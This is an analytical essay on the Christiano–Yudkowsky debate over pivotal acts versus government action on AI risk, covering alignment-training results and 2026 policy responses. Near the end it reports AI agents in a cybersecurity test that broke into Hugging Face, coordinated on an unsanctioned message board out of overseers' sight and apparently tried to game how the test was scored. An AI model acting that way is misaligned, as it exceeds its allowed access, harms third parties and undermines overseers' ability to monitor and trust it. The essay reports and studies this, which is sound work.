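Software verification offers the clearest support for Christiano's argument about checking. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how the company's Claude model wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had once taken 20 person-years. A reviewer does not have to trust Claude or follow its reasoning, because a proof-checking program accepts only valid steps. The work also removes some weaknesses that an unaligned AI could exploit.

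People still have to decide what to prove, and Wentworth's objection applies to that decision. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. Nobody has defined "this AI is aligned" as a property that a program could check, so alignment researchers cannot yet use the method on their central problem.

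Experiments on alignment training bear on whether AI becomes useful for safety before it becomes dangerous, because an AI research assistant is safe to use only if its good behaviour lasts as it takes on harder work. The results are partly encouraging. In "Teaching Claude Why", Kutasov et al. (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories of AI systems behaving well.

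When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but it did no better on separate audits. This supports Wentworth's point about checking, since anyone who looked only at the test would have overestimated the model's safety. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some good behaviour carries over to new situations, but developers cannot yet count on it, and they have not had to test it on a model that could overpower them.

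## Whether to rely on one actor's power or on governments and institutions

A developer with a safe and useful AI would still have to choose between stopping its rivals by itself and working through governments. Christiano's disagreement 6 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is about this choice. He argues from four premises:

1. Enough hard power to restrict computers worldwide is also enough to dictate a new world order.
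2. States would respond forcefully to a laboratory with such power.
3. A secret takeover is much harder than Yudkowsky supposes.
4. Ordinary policy influence is more likely to succeed than humanity is to survive on Yudkowsky's estimate.

### Power over computers and power over states

Yudkowsky has more or less accepted the first premise. He told Wei Dai that if nanomachines could find and melt the world's GPU farms, making them melt other things, or threatening to, would probably not be much harder. Others have looked for gentler acts. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested using AGI to build computer emulations of human brains. Thousands of fast-thinking copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene "in a more surgical way". This would destroy less property, but a laboratory that intervened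 inside a country would still be overriding that country's government.

Commenters discussed what happens after the act in *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a thread about Critch's views. One pointed out that every government would treat a laboratory that melted the GPUs as an enemy, and that countries would then rebuild their chip factories and be more hostile than before. The laboratory would have to defeat their armed forces and then govern, or persuade the existing governments to obey it. Another commenter suggested using AI-written propaganda to avoid a fight. The first replied that this too would turn the AI team into a world government, and doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one.

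Practical problems make secrecy hard to keep. An engineer who read Critch's post objected that thinking of a solution had been less than 1% of the work on every hardware and software system he had helped to build. A laboratory making nanomachines would need new factories, wait 12 to 15 weeks for ordinary electronic components, and repair designs that failed when first tried. Meanwhile, its technicians would talk in bars and its competitors would try to hire them. He compared the task with Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, probably two states, designed it for a single known target, and it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the machines, whereas a pivotal act has to reach nearly every rival.

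A vastly superhuman AI might avoid many of these delays, so the objection is strongest against a laboratory whose AI is only somewhat better than people. The delays would also slow an unaligned AI that was trying to take over, so anyone who cites them against pivotal acts should also expect somewhat more time to notice such an AI.

The fourth premise is compatible with Christiano's own doubts about how well governments would cope (agreements 3, 12 and 13), because he claims only that policy is more likely to work than a pivotal act, and he considers both unlikely to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 10% chance of aligning an AI strong enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, and then a 30% chance of using the AI before a government steps in. The plan has a 3% chance of working, so policy is the better option if its chance is even slightly higher. If the chance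 of alignment were 80%, the plan would have a 24% chance of working, and policy would have to exceed that.

Pessimism about alignment therefore weakens the case for a pivotal act, which is awkward for Yudkowsky. He could reply that a political halt only postpones the alignment problem, which is true, but it would give researchers more time to solve it than a race would.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about governments, but Christiano has not shown that Yudkowsky contradicts himself. A policy that ended the danger would be one way for humanity to survive, so someone who gives humanity almost no chance of survival must already think such a policy very unlikely.

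### The harm done by planning one

Critch criticised the same plan in April 2022, two months before Christiano's post, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He thinks the intention to shut down all rival AGI projects by force does damage long before anyone acts on it. He counts hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, automated media campaigns and threats as force.

A laboratory that intends to carry out a pivotal act has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As the staff grows, colleagues who hold ordinary opinions start to look like potential traitors. If the team ever gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. People who leave the laboratory take its plans with them. Rivals who learn that someone may attack their buildings fear for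 their safety, race harder and take more risks.

Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI leaks onto the internet, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build that capability. He also thinks they will not need to, because a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. The company can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring about regulation.

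John Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act apart from the intentions leading up to it, and that those intentions would already have frightened other laboratories and institutions. Wentworth understood this argument but still thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others would react to the intention.

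Wentworth was right to ask for a comparison, but his own is extreme. He put joint action's chance of success two orders of magnitude below that of acting alone, so if acting alone has a 3% chance, joint action has 0.03%. He gave no calculation for this gap, and it implies the sort of confidence about governments that Christiano criticized in Yudkowsky.

Bensinger worried that Critch would make the subject shameful. People who thought a pivotal act necessary would then stop discussing it openly, and might rush into a badly prepared one at the last minute. He also argued that refusing to act can be safe only in a narrow sense. When US regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied to Bensinger that planned pivotal acts had perhaps a 2–5% chance of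 being the solution, and that the LessWrong forum already gave gentler proposals too little attention. Bensinger's point about open debate is sound, but it doesn't answer Critch's main worry, since a laboratory preparing to attack its rivals frightens them in a way that public discussion does not.

### Yudkowsky's replies on politics

Yudkowsky had replied twice on the politics of pivotal acts before Christiano's post. He told Critch that getting humanity to build an emergency shutdown system sounded "obviously impossible in real life", but that he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch's side could do it. He suggested that they start with something that ought to be vastly simpler, a ban on gain-of-function research. In this research, scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily between people.

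Yudkowsky's other reply was to Wei Dai, who expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as it carried out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky conceded that he saw no realistic political route to a pivotal act, even if alignment were solved. He did not think the owners of the big laboratories or their governments would knowingly go along with one, though he expected them to keep making AI more powerful until it destroyed the world by accident. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. He still thought the political problem looked much less impossible than alignment.

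Wei Dai doubted that Singapore could protect anyone, because larger states would want the AI for themselves and Singapore would be under great legal and diplomatic pressure after helping to destroy so much foreign property. One reply was that nobody would want to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. But then the plan would be safe only because the laboratory could threaten every other state, and Christiano said that such a threat would provoke them.

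Yudkowsky's plan needs both the politics and alignment to go well, so it also doesn't help him much that the politics are easier. Wei Dai worried that people might solve alignment by luck and still lose the world because nobody had worked on the politics.

### The gain-of-function test

We can check Yudkowsky's challenge against the US government's record on gain-of-function research. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that US officials called the virologist Michael Imperiale to a meeting in early 2012 and gave him two draft papers about attempts to alter a deadly bird flu virus, possibly enabling it to spread among humans. A foreign government considered one draft too dangerous to post or email. The US government paused funding for some such experiments in 2014, then lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case.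 It adopted a broader framework in May 2024.

That framework was barely in operation when Donald Trump won his second term. In early 2025, The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* described Trump as ready to ban the work by executive order and virologists as suddenly sidelined. On 5 May 2025, he signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and suspended it within the United States until officials wrote a new policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

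The order has real force, but it does not meet Yudkowsky's challenge. It governs what the US government pays for, so it does not directly stop scientists who have private money or work for other governments. It also came 13 years after the meeting with Imperiale and followed a pandemic that many Americans blamed on a laboratory. So Yudkowsky was largely right about how slowly governments act, though he overstated it if he meant they would do nothing.

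How much this predicts about AI is less clear. One reader asked why the International Atomic Energy Agency exists if governments are so hopeless, and pointed out that gain-of-function research belongs to a decades-old bureaucracy. A head of government also has a more personal reason to fear an AI that could replace governments than an experiment with a virus. But far richer companies would oppose a ban on AI.

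### What the pandemic predicts

Christiano said that COVID-19 had lowered his confidence in humanity. Kulveit, who had dealt with government advisers during the pandemic, drew a more hopeful lesson in a comment on Christiano's post. He noted that early responses ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. He saw a decent chance of a somewhat productive response to AI and thought that improving this chance was an important opportunity.

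Wei Dai doubted that Taiwan was typical. Kulveit named other places that had mostly acted sensibly early on, including Australia, Czechia, Iceland, New Zealand and Vietnam. Wei Dai then asked what had made the difference, and recalled reading that earlier experience with SARS mattered a great deal. He argued that the variation among governments gives little reason for hope if good responses depended on advantages that most governments will not have when they face AI.

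The variation shows that not all governments are hopeless, and that good advice might change what some of them do. But a country that handled COVID-19 well could protect many of its own people by closing its borders, whereas good AI policy in Taiwan would not protect anyone from a lethal system built elsewhere. The governments of the few countries able to build such a system matter most, so the poor early American response is more worrying than an average across countries would suggest. Preparation also helps a state respond well. A commenter on Critch's post observed that a shock can change politicians' priorities, though it does not make them smarter. Someone who had already met the regulators and arranged vaccine factories and trial designs before COVID-19 could have got approval much faster.

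### From laboratories to treaties

Both men have since turned to public policy. In October 2023 Christiano published "Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation". Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer states in advance what protections each dangerous ability in its models would require, and commits to pausing if it cannot provide them. Christiano thought that good policies could greatly reduce the risk and make effective regulation more likely. He wrote that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk further, but that it would be costly and politically difficult, and he did not want it to be the only option. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The following year the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which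 suggests that an election can quickly change what an official is able to do.

Yudkowsky asked governments for much more in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a March 2023 TIME article. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that states should track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggested making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

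His institute, MIRI, also changed course. It announced in 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train AI and require monitoring of all but small clusters of advanced chips.

Katja Grace had described the choice between these approaches in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). Someone who fears that a machine will seize control of the world can try to build another that seizes control first and does less harm. Grace thought it was obviously worth considering how to stop people from building such machines at all.

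Yudkowsky now campaigns for the halt that Grace had in mind. He has not retracted his argument for pivotal acts, and he still holds that somebody must stop everyone. But he publicly proposes that states do this before anyone has AGI, which would not require an aligned AI or a laboratory with a decisive strategic advantage. This brings him closer to Christiano on who should act, though he has never said that governments are likely to agree to a halt.

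The airstrike proposal also weakens Yudkowsky's argument in "AGI Ruin" that if humans could stop the other developers without AI, they could do it today. The strongest states probably can, because their air forces can destroy data centres. Their leaders do not think it necessary, but changing their minds does not require better AI weapons.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described how states might use such means in "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025). They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured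 AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

If they are right, Christiano's second premise holds even for a superpower, and a private laboratory would have even less chance. But the threat works only if rivals notice the bid in time, and a fast takeoff inside an existing data centre might leave them only a few weeks. States could also misread each other's projects and start a war over an AI that was not dangerous.

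### Warnings and responses in 2026

Critch and Christiano both expected convincing evidence of danger to move institutions. Some such evidence appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

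On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. This support fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of developers who do not want to be stopped, though none of these leaders has agreed to stop alone.

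In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei (November 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios (December 2026) reported in "AI leaders beg" that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones. Sacks's response also shows that a warning can persuade the people closest to the technology without persuading an official who distrusts their motives.

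California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A court can impose penalties or order changes, so a lawsuit has more force than a letter. But the state sued four months after the break-in, and this kind of liability deters developers only from disasters that leave somebody able to sue.

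Some binding rules were already in place. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Legislators passed both laws before the break-in, so neither is evidence that the break-in influenced them. Amodei's idea that a government could block a training run goes well beyond the California law, but it is still only a proposal.

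International action has so far consisted of promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents ("AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", The Next Web, November 2026). The text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, two of the largest American developers.
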